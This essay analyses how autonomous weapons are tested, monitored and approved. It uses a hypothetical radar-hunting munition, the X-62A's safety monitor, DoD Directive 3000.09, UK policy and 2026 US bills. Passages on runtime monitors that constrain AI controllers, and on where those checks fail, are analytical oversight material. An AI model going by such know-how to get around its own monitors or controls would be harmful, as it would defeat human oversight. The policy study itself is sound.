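Auto GCAS monitors human pilots, but similar limits can also constrain learned software, as they do on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits to keep it within a safe range. Engineers first proved the system in the late 1990s and left its core unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. A major advantage of a monitor is that, in principle, engineers can replace the main controller without proving the monitor again, as long as the monitor makes no assumptions about that controller.

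Three companies and a university laboratory have used this to fly different AI programs on the aircraft over multiple flights, according to DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency. The programs later flew dogfights, and Edwards Air Force Base says the safety pilots on board never had to switch off the AI. The base also says the Air Force had previously prohibited machine learning in flight because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. In more recent tests, the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, DefenseScoop reports.

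These flights show that a well-tested set of limits can make it reasonable to fly experimental software, but they are weak evidence about the software itself. Even if all 27 intercepts were faultless, they would rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. The number of times the safety trips took over would be more informative, because an AI program that never came near a limit deserves more trust than one that the trips repeatedly overrode. The pilots were also a second backup who could see and judge the situation, and the munition would have no such backup.

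### What monitors can limit on the example munition

A monitor is useful when the limit is simple, the munition can detect that it is about to cross that limit, and a safe action is still available. Several functions meet these conditions fairly well.

| Function | Limit a monitor could enforce | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and arming | Warhead stays safe until sensors register launch and a set time has passed | A faulty sensor or switch |
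| Flight | Maximum speed and bank; minimum height outside a dive | Motor or control failure |
| Abort at the boundary | No closer than 235 m by computed position | False satellite signals |
| Abort at 30 minutes | Backup starts when a separate clock runs out | Failure of the backup itself |
| Attack rule | No dive unless both recognisers agree | Both recognisers are wrong |
| Final tracking | Abort if the aim point moves more than 20 m during the dive | A wrong object within 20 m |
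| Camera recognition | Reject objects shorter than 7 m or longer than 14 m | A lorry of the right length |

The last row shows that a monitor can do little about recognition errors. A length check would reject cars and the largest cranes, and a reviewer could understand every line of its code. But it would accept an ordinary lorry or a plywood decoy that was 10 metres long. Each additional rule about shape or height would remove some errors, but a monitor with enough rules to recognise radars reliably would itself be a complex recogniser and would need the same testing as the first.

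Monitors can therefore limit where and when the munition attacks much better than what it attacks. If, ten minutes into the flight, the munition mistakes a farmer's truck in the middle of the square for a radar, the attack breaks no limit on place or time. A monitor also cannot restore a jammed radio link. It could make the munition abort after a minute without contact, but the enemy could then stop every attack by jamming the link.

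With a verified monitor, the proof that the system stays inside the square holds whatever the main software does, so nobody has to test every search pattern to establish it. Some enthusiasts claim that such a monitor also makes it unnecessary to test the main system. But Hobbs and colleagues, who strongly favour monitors, write that they are not a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

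One reason to test the main software is that monitors and backups can also fail. Suppose the munition's backup fails in 1 of every 100 interventions. If the main software heads for the boundary on half of all flights, the munition will leave the square about once in 200 flights. If testing and improvement reduce that to once in 1,000 flights, the munition will leave about once in 100,000, which makes it 500 times less likely to leave the square with the same monitor. These figures assume that the two failures are independent, which is untrue if both depend on the same false satellite position.

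The main system also has to do its job, since a munition whose monitor aborts nearly every flight is militarily useless.

Engineers can still avoid some testing by using monitors. To test the boundary monitor, they can command the munition to fly at the boundary, so that every flight produces an intervention and counts towards the 299 successes needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100. They could then use more of their remaining trials to test the camera recogniser, which no proof or monitor adequately covers.

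## Legal review and approval for use

A lawyer and senior officials must decide whether the evidence from trials, simulations and proofs of the example munition is good enough. The lawyer judges whether armed forces could use the munition lawfully, and the officials judge whether to put it into service. None of them will fly it, so they depend on what testers tell them.

### Article 36 and the legal reviewer

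Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Some weapons are unlawful everywhere, either because a treaty bans them, as with blinding lasers, or because nobody can direct them at a particular military target. Others are lawful only in some places, so a reviewer may approve them with conditions.

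The article sets no procedure for reviews. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but conducts reviews anyway. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a review before a military service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

The example munition's recognisers help distinguish soldiers from civilians, so their performance is part of the legal question. A lawyer reviewing a rifle needs little test data on this, because the person holding the rifle makes the distinction. For the munition, the lawyer needs error rates for each kind of object it may encounter, separated by terrain and weather. The lawyer also needs to know how far the munition can stray outside its square, how it behaves when the enemy jams it, what the warhead does to its surroundings, and what the operator will know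 at launch.

A single overall error rate could badly mislead the lawyer, because the munition is much more likely to attack the wrong object in a crowded port than in a nearly empty desert. With a separate error rate for each place, the lawyer could approve the munition for the desert and forbid it in the port.

The law sets no permitted error rate, so the lawyer can't approve or reject the munition by comparing either figure with a legal limit. They have to judge whether commanders could direct it at military targets in the expected conditions and take the precautions the law requires. They also have to judge how reliable the figures are, because a report of "no wrong attacks over ports" is weak evidence if it comes from a few dozen flights.

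### When nobody can predict the behaviour

Nobody can predict exactly where one artillery shell will land, but gunners know from thousands of firings how widely shells scatter, and they can aim so that the whole area of scatter stays clear of a village. A lawyer can approve such a weapon because the commander can plan around its errors.

The example munition is like the shell if testers know how often it attacks wrongly in the approved desert, even though they can't predict which flights will go wrong. Over ground unlike the test sites, they don't know the rate either, which is a much more serious problem because the lawyer has no basis for writing restrictions that would limit the errors. Unless engineers can explain how the recogniser works, the lawyer has good reason to approve the munition only for use in conditions very close to those of the tests.

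In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, mainly because such weapons are likely to be indiscriminate. They would also prohibit using autonomous weapons against people. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use, allow use only where no civilians are present, and require human supervisors who can intervene in time. The example munition, which attacks only military equipment in one square for 30 minutes, would meet most of these limits in an empty desert, but an enemy who jammed its link would prevent timely intervention.

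The United States, the United Kingdom and some other states have preferred to apply existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons, through testing and national reviews. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the ministry's aim at the UN as promoting norms on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Defenders of this view argue that a new ban would either repeat existing law or block weapons that could spare civilians by being more accurate.

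If the evidence that a weapon is predictable is weak, a state carrying out a national review can approve the weapon anyway without telling anyone. A treaty could put the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. The Red Cross has the better case on this point, although other states would find it hard to check a target recogniser that is kept secret. States would still need to test weapons under a treaty, since somebody would have to decide whether a weapon's effects were "sufficiently" predictable.

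The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. States asked the expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in late 2026, and left open whether the agreement would be binding. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had called for a binding treaty by 2026. After the 2026 sessions the group had a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically restricted them, so each state still decides for itself whether to approve them for use.

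### The two senior reviews

The Directive sets out two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The table summarises what the Department of Defense requires these officials to verify.

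| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, procedures and training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish within the intended limits, or else stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
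| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in conditions and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests assess performance in such conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the interface is understandable |
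| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The first review could stop a bad design at little cost. An official who asked how the example munition stays inside its square would learn that its 200-metre margin is too small in a strong tailwind.

The second list has two weaknesses. First, it has no separate items for time and area or for the risk to non-targets. The Directive's general policy still covers both, but officials who worked only from the list might not ask whether the finished munition stays inside the square as well as it was designed to. Second, the testing item requires an assessment "consistent with the potential consequences" of a wrong attack but sets no pass mark. The Directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of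 risk and reliability, but it contains no such threshold.

The approving officials take advice from a working group that includes lawyers, AI specialists, military staff and a representative of the operational test office. The head of that office is not an approving official, so the officials could approve a weapon that the testers thought unready.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do some systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, or if they defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, but they may select only objects as targets, not people. The example munition is not exempt because it searches for targets on its own and the operator may be unable to stop it.

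Phalanx on a crewed ship is exempt, and so would be a Patriot battery defending a base in a supervised automatic mode. The exemption makes sense because these weapons protect people from attacks that arrive too fast for individual approval. But it depends on a weapon's role and doesn't take its record into account. Aircraft count as objects, so Patriot would qualify even though its mistakes in 2003 killed three people in friendly aircraft.

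The 2023 Directive also widened the exemption. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, explains that the previous version covered supervised weapons only if people were stationed with them, so someone could shut down a faulty one by hand. The new version also covers supervised weapons that defend a base from somewhere else or defend an uncrewed ship. The supervisor then depends on a communications link, which can fail or come under attack.

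Weapons that don't require a senior review, or that receive a waiver, still need testing and a legal review. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The Directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts, so a weapon fielded in an emergency could remain in service for years without a senior review.

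### From "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence"

The 2012 Directive stated that testing and training would "ensure" that autonomous weapons function as anticipated. The 2023 version changed this to "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, calls this a softer requirement. But the 2023 section on testing still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that the weapons function as anticipated.

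The new phrase describes more accurately what tests can do, but it does not define "sufficient" numerically. After 30 test flights with no wrongful attacks, an official could truthfully report 95 per cent confidence that the munition attacks wrongly on fewer than 1 flight in 10, and call this sufficient. The Department could prevent this by setting a maximum failure rate and a minimum confidence level for each weapon before its trials begin.

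Other changes in 2023 made the rules stricter. The old version required limits only on how long an engagement could last, and the new one also requires limits on its area. Scharre concludes that the Department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The new version also requires programmes to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review, so a service can no longer skip the review because nobody raised the question.

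### Britain's JSP 936

The British equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It covers military AI in general, from office software to front-line systems. In response, 17 organisations, including the Army and the defence laboratory, each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. The ministry says these officers submit yearly statements, backed by auditable evidence, that their organisations follow the AI policy.

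These officers make sure that their organisation has the procedures, training and specialists to test and certify systems, but they leave the work on each system to technical experts and the team delivering it. The yearly statement therefore covers an organisation's procedures, while the American senior review covers a particular weapon. An organisation could have good procedures overall and still have one badly tested munition. However, it must account for its procedures every year, whereas an American weapon that never changes substantially needs no further senior review after fielding.

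The ministry describes its progress as "at a formative stage", with gaps in skills and data management. The United Kingdom must also carry out Article 36 reviews, regardless of what JSP 936 requires, because it is a party to Additional Protocol I.

### Assurance cases

The ministry defines assurance as gathering evidence and organizing it into a logical argument that helps decision makers judge how much confidence a system deserves. Engineers call the written version an assurance case. It starts with a main claim, such as "the example munition is acceptably safe to use in the approved desert", divides that claim into smaller ones, and links each to evidence.

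| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The munition stays inside its square | Proof about the boundary monitor; measured turns | False satellite signals |
| It attacks wrongly on fewer than 1 flight in 100 | 299 flights without a wrong attack | Test sites too similar; new decoys |
| The operator can tell whether conditions match the approval | Trials with ordinary crews | Traffic that arrives after launch |
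| This copy runs the software that testers examined | Checksum; factory records | An error in the list of approved versions |

With this layout, an official can see that an impressive proof in the first row depends on satellite signals that an enemy can falsify, and can also see how doubts add up. If the official is 95 per cent sure of each of the four claims, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80 per cent, because the four doubts of 5 per cent may not overlap.

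An assurance case can become a way to defend a decision already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, a similar kind of document, was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. One remedy is to have a separate team look for flaws in the argument, and to keep the team's unanswered objections in the document that the official signs.

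### What a certificate tells the operator

The operator receives the official's approval as a certificate or notice. It means that a responsible authority accepted the evidence for one version of the munition within a stated operating envelope. It doesn't show whether an individual munition has a cracked wing or whether the area it is sent to contains an airport. It also doesn't make a particular attack lawful, because the people who plan and launch the attack keep their own legal duties.

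A certificate may also omit how much evidence supported the approval. One munition might have completed 299 flights without a wrong attack, and another only 30 before an official decided that this was enough. If both certificates read "approved for desert use", the operator cannot tell from them that the second munition was approved on about a tenth of the evidence.

A more useful certificate would list the software version, the operating envelope, the failure rate that the tests ruled out and the known weaknesses. The Department of Defense already requires combatant commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their testing and certification, which commanders can do only if they know what the testing covered.

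### Cummings's argument for certification

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that good certification would protect people better than human control at the moment of attack.

She begins with "meaningful human control", a standard that many supporters of a ban want. The phrase could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches until impact and can abort. She is right that these are very different. But "certification" is no clearer until somebody sets the standard, and she acknowledges that the international standards she wants don't exist yet.

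Her next premise is that people make poor decisions during an attack, when they are under stress and short of time and information. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown. The Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns also support this premise. But the F-15 pilots went wrong partly because the controller talking to them didn't know about the helicopters, although another controller did. An autonomous weapon without that information might have made the same mistake.

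Cummings argues that the most meaningful human decisions come earlier, when commanders and lawyers choose the target and the conditions for attacking it. In 1999 an American satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Faulty maps contributed to the wrong coordinates, and reviewers missed the error. The case shows that much depends on the early decision and that careful planners can still get it wrong. The 2026 missile strike on the school in Minab appears to be similar.

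A final human check of the target might have prevented either strike. Cummings rightly objects that time pressure makes such a check unreliable, but an unreliable check can still be worth having. If an operator stops only three in ten wrong attacks and rarely stops a correct one, removing the operator would allow those three to go ahead.

Her fourth premise is that machines already outperform pilots against fixed, well-mapped targets. A Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a building from more than 1,000 miles away, accurate to within metres, with no pilot to tire or be shot down. This is convincing for buildings, but people select those buildings in advance, so a Tomahawk used this way is semi-autonomous under the Directive's definition. Its accuracy is weak evidence about a munition that has to find its own targets.

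Cummings concludes from these premises that weapons need two kinds of certification. People should certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. Rigorous tests should then show that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. If a weapon can meet this standard for moving or unexpected targets, she thinks armed forces have an obligation to use it. She would place the burden of proof on manufacturers and the armed forces, and end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

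In 2019, Cummings thought weapons relying on machine learning were far from meeting this standard, because engineers could not predict when a vision system would misidentify something and did not know how to test for such errors. She therefore wanted humans to keep control when targets were changing and uncertain. Recognition systems have improved since then, but the example munition would still have to meet the standard before her argument supported launching it without supervision.

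Measuring whether a munition is "better than people" would also be difficult. Suppose crews attack the wrong object 2 per cent of the time and the munition does so 1 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 per cent risk of finding one where none exists, testers would need about 1,800 trials of each. The average could also hide a dangerous weakness, because a munition might outperform crews overall but do far worse than them in ports.

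Her argument is strongest against relying on an operator who has a few seconds and a vague display, and much weaker as a case for removing one who has time to check. It also depends on a certifier with enough staff and independence to reject a weapon that its own government wants.

### Fewer overseers

In the United States, the offices that would have to do this work have lost staff and standing. In May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 people to 46. A later budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, leaving it even less able to question a military service's evidence.

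The Department's chief AI office has lost standing too. It used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary, but in August 2025 the Department put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of it, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 review that included the survey of ten AI projects. A division of the AI office helps programmes follow the Department's guidelines on responsible AI. NPR reports that the division had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and that GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest.

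Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with those guidelines. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the guidelines come from a memo and are not binding the way a department instruction is. The Pentagon agreed to address the understaffing and define more clearly how it oversees responsible AI, but had done neither by 22 October.

The Department has made speed a priority. Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and sets new development timelines. The strategy also created a board that can waive the Department's own rules, including those on testing, but not requirements in statute. It aims to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. That aim concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, and not munitions. If the 30-day limit were applied to the example munition's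 recogniser, testers would have to complete about ten flights a day to reach 299.

Companies that supply AI are now less able to set their own limits on its use. The Arms Control Association reports that in January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Without supplier limits, more depends on the Pentagon's own reviews, and the president has ordered it to rewrite the Directive that governs them.

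### The case for speed

In a January speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles of months and years "unacceptable" and argued that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Senators Coons and Reed (2026), who support tighter rules, accept part of this argument. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, they warn that China and Russia are adopting military AI at an accelerating pace and that the United States could lose a decisive advantage if it fails to match them, but they add that speed must come with care.

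The same urgency lies behind the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to unite the services' scattered drone efforts and build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating.

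Delaying approval can add expense and lead to deaths, because pilots may have to attack the same radars in crewed aircraft while officials consider the example munition. Long trials can also produce outdated evidence. If the enemy introduces a new decoy every three months, it will have introduced four more by the end of a year of testing against the first. In that case, a short test against the current decoy might be more informative.

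This argument supports testing faster, which requires more testers, ranges and data, much better than it supports halving the test office. The GAO review behind *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* presents better testing policy as a way to get weapons to troops sooner. The UK ministry similarly warns that without proper assurance, armed forces risk using systems too soon, while they are unsafe, or too late. Hegseth's comparison also depends on the product. An office assistant's mistakes mostly waste time, and people can correct them the next week, but nobody can undo a munition's attack on the wrong vehicle.

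### The Coons-Reed bill

The Directive is departmental policy, so the Department can waive or rewrite it. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that Senators Coons and Reed introduced on 8 June 2026, would put much of it into law. Each verification of an autonomous weapon would be valid for three years, after which the weapon would need another. A verification would also cover "substantially similar" variants of the weapon. The bill would make the director of operational testing responsible for ensuring that each covered weapon gets realistic tests.

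The bill is weaker than the Directive in one respect, because the under secretary for research and engineering would conduct both reviews and would only have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The same under secretary now oversees the chief AI office, whose job includes getting AI adopted. The workload could also be heavy, because the bill covers AI capabilities as well as weapons. GAO reports that the Department had 378 AI uses in February 2026. If all of them needed verification every three years, the under secretary would have to complete an average of 126 a year, or about one every two working days. The bill's exceptions would reduce that number, but a busy official could still end up signing what the staff recommend.

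The under secretary could also temporarily waive an updated legal review during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The bill allows a waiver "for longer than one year", which may be a drafting error for "no longer than one year".

The bill's rules on human control are more complicated than its publicity suggests. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) states that operators would have to remain able to monitor autonomous systems and deactivate them manually. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo saying this requirement would apply only until AI systems reach "a reliability threshold". The bill contains no numerical threshold. It exempts a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the Secretary of Defense has reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable than verified alternatives that people supervise continuously. The Secretary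 must also notify the congressional defence committees, any of which can block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

This exception is close to Cummings's standard, and the example munition would probably need it because an enemy can jam its link. But an exempt weapon would not be subject to the bill's general requirements, including the three-year limit and the testing duties of the director of operational testing. Read literally, the bill would therefore require less further checking of these weapons than of others, even though people supervise them least. The drafters could fix this by exempting such weapons only from the human monitoring requirement.

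A rival bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), keeps the requirement that three senior officials review a weapon before development, and makes a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. An uncrewed weapon that loses its communications link may attack only targets, or types of target, that an operator has already selected. The example munition could probably continue its attack under that rule, because its operator has selected mobile air-defence radars as a type.

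The Senate Armed Services Committee included most of the Coons-Reed text in its June draft of the annual defence bill and, according to the Arms Control Association, added a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's shorter version required the Pentagon to update its own directive and gave it more discretion. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two chambers' bills, but the committee did not make clear in its announcement whether the Coons-Reed provisions survived. The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists sections on the operational test office's deputy directors and on an alternative testing pathway, but no general framework for approving autonomous weapons. If no other part of the act contains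 one, the senior reviews will continue to depend on a directive that the Pentagon can change.

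## Re-testing weapons that change after approval

An approval covers one version of a weapon for a stated range of operating conditions. Later, developers may update the software, the weapon may store information from earlier missions, or the enemy may buy new equipment. The approving authority then has to work out how much of its evidence still applies, which depends on what has changed.

### Four kinds of change

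Fixed software behaves differently in different surroundings. The example munition steers differently in a crosswind than in still air and attacks on only some flights, but it always runs the program that testers examined, so all the earlier evidence holds as long as conditions stay inside the envelope. An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after approval, through updates, learning or stored memory.

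The most common change is retraining, in which developers collect new pictures, train a new version of the camera recogniser and send it to every unit. Evidence about the motor, the warhead and the navigation software still holds. The proof that the boundary monitor keeps the munition inside its square also holds, provided that the new recogniser doesn't slow down the computer that runs the monitor. Testers have to examine the recogniser again, and the 299 flights without a wrong attack count for less because they used the old version.

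A system that learns or stores information in the field is harder to verify. The example munition does neither, but suppose that each operator's tablet kept a list of objects that earlier munitions had rejected and told the next munition to skip them. After a month, 50 tablets would hold 50 different lists, and testers would have examined none of the resulting systems. The program's checksum would still match the approved one. A checksum that included the list would differ on every tablet, so the operator would have no approved checksum to compare it with.

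Designers can keep some of the test evidence valid by restricting what the memory can do. Because this list can only make the munition skip objects, earlier tests still show how often it wrongly accepts an object it inspects. They no longer show how often it misses radars, since the enemy could park a radar where a crane stood yesterday. The number of wrong attacks per flight could also rise, because a munition that skips a real radar keeps searching and inspects more objects.

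The enemy or the place can change even when the weapon stays the same. If the enemy starts using a new decoy, the munition still turns in the same distance and aborts at the same time, but its record against the old decoys is weak evidence of how it will perform against the new one. This is called distribution shift, and the munition's records may not show it.

| What changes | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew | New version number? |
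|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed software meets different conditions inside the envelope | All of it | None | No |
| Developers retrain the recogniser | Hardware, hand-written software, boundary monitor | Camera recognition, whole flights | Yes |
| The system stores memory in the field | Functions that the memory cannot affect | Everything the memory can affect, on each copy | No |
| The enemy or the place changes | Functions that the change does not affect | Usually both recognisers | No |

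An operator who checks the software version before launch would therefore notice only the retraining.

Developers were historically expected to switch off learning before deployment, which avoids the problem of stored memory, according to *Should you Rely on That AI?*. The paper is an account of a January 2021 workshop from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory. It also argues that a system that keeps learning needs testing throughout its life. Such testing creates a contractual problem because the companies that develop military systems are typically responsible for their performance only until fielding.

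### Regression testing

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. Engineers should rerun the tests for the whole system, because a change to one part can break another in ways that tests of the changed part alone would miss. For instance, the munition's processor might take longer to search a bigger library of radar signals, which would delay the camera recogniser and make the munition aim at where the target was a moment ago.

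At a tenth of a second per picture, the recogniser can process 1,000 recorded scenes in under two minutes, whereas flying 299 live tests costs about $30 million for each new version. Most of the evidence about a retrained recogniser will therefore come from recordings and simulations, so how testers interpret the results matters a great deal.

Suppose version one labels 940 of 1,000 test scenes correctly and version two labels 960 correctly. Comparing the two versions scene by scene gives this table:

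| | Version two right | Version two wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version one right | 910 | 30 | 940 |
| Version one wrong | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

Version two corrected 50 errors and introduced 30. The overall improvement is probably real, since two equally good versions would produce a split this uneven only about 3 per cent of the time. But a tester who compared only the totals, 940 and 960, would miss the 30 new errors.

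Now suppose that 40 of the scenes contain a marked ambulance, and that all 30 new errors are in those scenes. Version one labelled every ambulance correctly, but version two labels three in four of them as air-defence radars. On the other 960 scenes, accuracy rose from 94 to 99 per cent, so overall accuracy still rose. Chance does not plausibly explain the pattern, because 30 errors scattered at random among the scenes that version one got right would include only one or two ambulances.

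The attack rule gives some protection, since the radio recogniser must also indicate a radar at the same spot. But ambulances drive to places that have just been attacked. If one munition destroys a radar while another nearby is still transmitting, an ambulance coming for the wounded may stop within a few tens of metres of the second radar, which the rule treats as the same spot. The next munition could then dive on the ambulance.

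In a total score, each of the 30 ambulances counts the same as a radar missed at dusk, which commanders and lawyers would not accept. The approving authority can instead name protected categories before the test, such as ambulances, buses and school buildings, and reject any version that gets worse in one of them. Each category then needs enough scenes to reveal a change. With four ambulances in the set instead of 40, version two might have got three wrong, and a tester could easily have overlooked them. Even 40 correct answers out of 40 rule out only an error rate above about 7 per cent. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 100, testers need correct answers on 299 varied pictures of ambulances, though these cost much less than 299 flights.

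This works only for categories that somebody thought of. A simple safeguard is to have a person look at every scene that the system got right before the change and wrong after it. Thirty pictures fit on one large screen, and anyone who saw them together would notice the ambulances, even if nobody had labelled them as a category.

Testers also have to keep the scenes away from the developer. If a developer trained 20 versions that each had a true accuracy of 94 per cent, with independent errors, the best would get about 954 of the 1,000 scenes right instead of 940 because of luck, and choosing it would look like progress. The same scenes become less informative with each release, because developers learn which ones caused trouble and collect training pictures like them. A test team therefore needs a supply of new scenes as well as the old set.

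### What the Directive requires after a change

Under Section 3 of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs the collection of data on a weapon after its initial operational testing. Any further change to the weapon must go through appropriate verification, validation and testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. This amounts to a requirement for regression testing, though the Directive doesn't use the term.

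The tests must also identify any new operating states. The glossary defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and a state transition matrix as a matrix that describes the system's ability to move from one such state to another. For the example munition, a simple version has four states:

| From | To search | To dive | To abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready on the launcher | Yes | No | No |
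| Search | – | Yes | Yes |
| Dive | No | – | Yes |
| Abort | No | No | – |

Suppose an update lets the munition circle and wait when a radar turns off its transmitter. Waiting is a new operating state, so the Directive requires additional tests of how the munition behaves in that state. Testers might check how far it drifts in a strong wind while circling, and whether it still aborts at 30 minutes. The update also adds entries to the matrix, because the munition can now go from searching to waiting, and from waiting to diving, aborting or searching again. Under the Directive, changes to the matrix may require new operational testing of the whole system.

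That second rule makes sense even when an update adds no state. If developers let the munition return from a dive to its search after losing sight of the target, they change one "No" in the table to "Yes". Every earlier figure for wrong attacks per flight depended on each flight containing at most one dive. After the change, a munition could dive several times in a flight and could attack the wrong object on any of those dives.

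Both rules on states depend on direction from the Director's office, which has lost about half its staff. A separate Department of Defense manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), gives procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

### Why listed states suit learned functions badly

After its camera recogniser is retrained and begins to mistake ambulances for radars, the weapon still has the same four states and the same matrix. It still goes from search to dive when both recognisers agree. Retraining changed which pictures make the camera recogniser agree, but the matrix contains nothing about pictures, so a tester who applied only the rules on states would find nothing new to test.

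The definition is too narrow to cover retraining unless "vector" is read broadly to include all the numbers inside the recogniser, and then it is too broad to use. Every retraining would create a new operating state, which is sensible, but so would almost every picture, because the numbers that the network computes from each picture also reflect the system's status. A memory of only 100 on-off values has about 10³⁰ possible states, and testers can't examine each of those, let alone the transitions between them.

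Hand-written software suits the re-testing rules better than neural networks do because programmers design it as a short list of modes and can trace which modes a changed line affects. Retraining a neural network may change most of its weights at once, and nobody can tell from the new weights which objects it now treats differently. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* warns that machine-learning systems often change chaotically when their inputs vary slightly, which makes comprehensive testing very difficult.

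The retrained version still has to be tested, because the Directive's general rule covers any further change. But the Directive doesn't specify what testing is "appropriate" or whether the recogniser counts as a critical safety feature. A developer could argue that the safety features are the arming switch and the abort, both of which still work. It would be better if the Directive required a fixed set of tests after any retraining, with results reported separately for each protected category.

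A modified weapon can require both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The Directive doesn't define "substantially differ", and a developer in a hurry has an incentive to describe every retraining as minor. The rule covers only modified weapons, so an unmodified munition facing a new decoy does not need another senior review.

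Monitoring is supposed to fill that gap. The service that owns the weapon must arrange for someone to identify when changes in its design or its surroundings require more testing. The Director's office sets standards for collecting data after fielding, and the Department's AI principles call for the ability to deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. These rules suit a weapon whose enemy changes, but they set no deadline and no level of error at which the service must act.

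The presidential memorandum of June 2026 set a 90-day deadline for updating the Directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that this is the Directive's first fixed revision cycle. The Department could use the annual reviews to add a rule on retraining.

### AI agents in military command

Stored memory causes the most trouble in AI agents. These programs pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own tools and sources of information, and may remember earlier work or delegate tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

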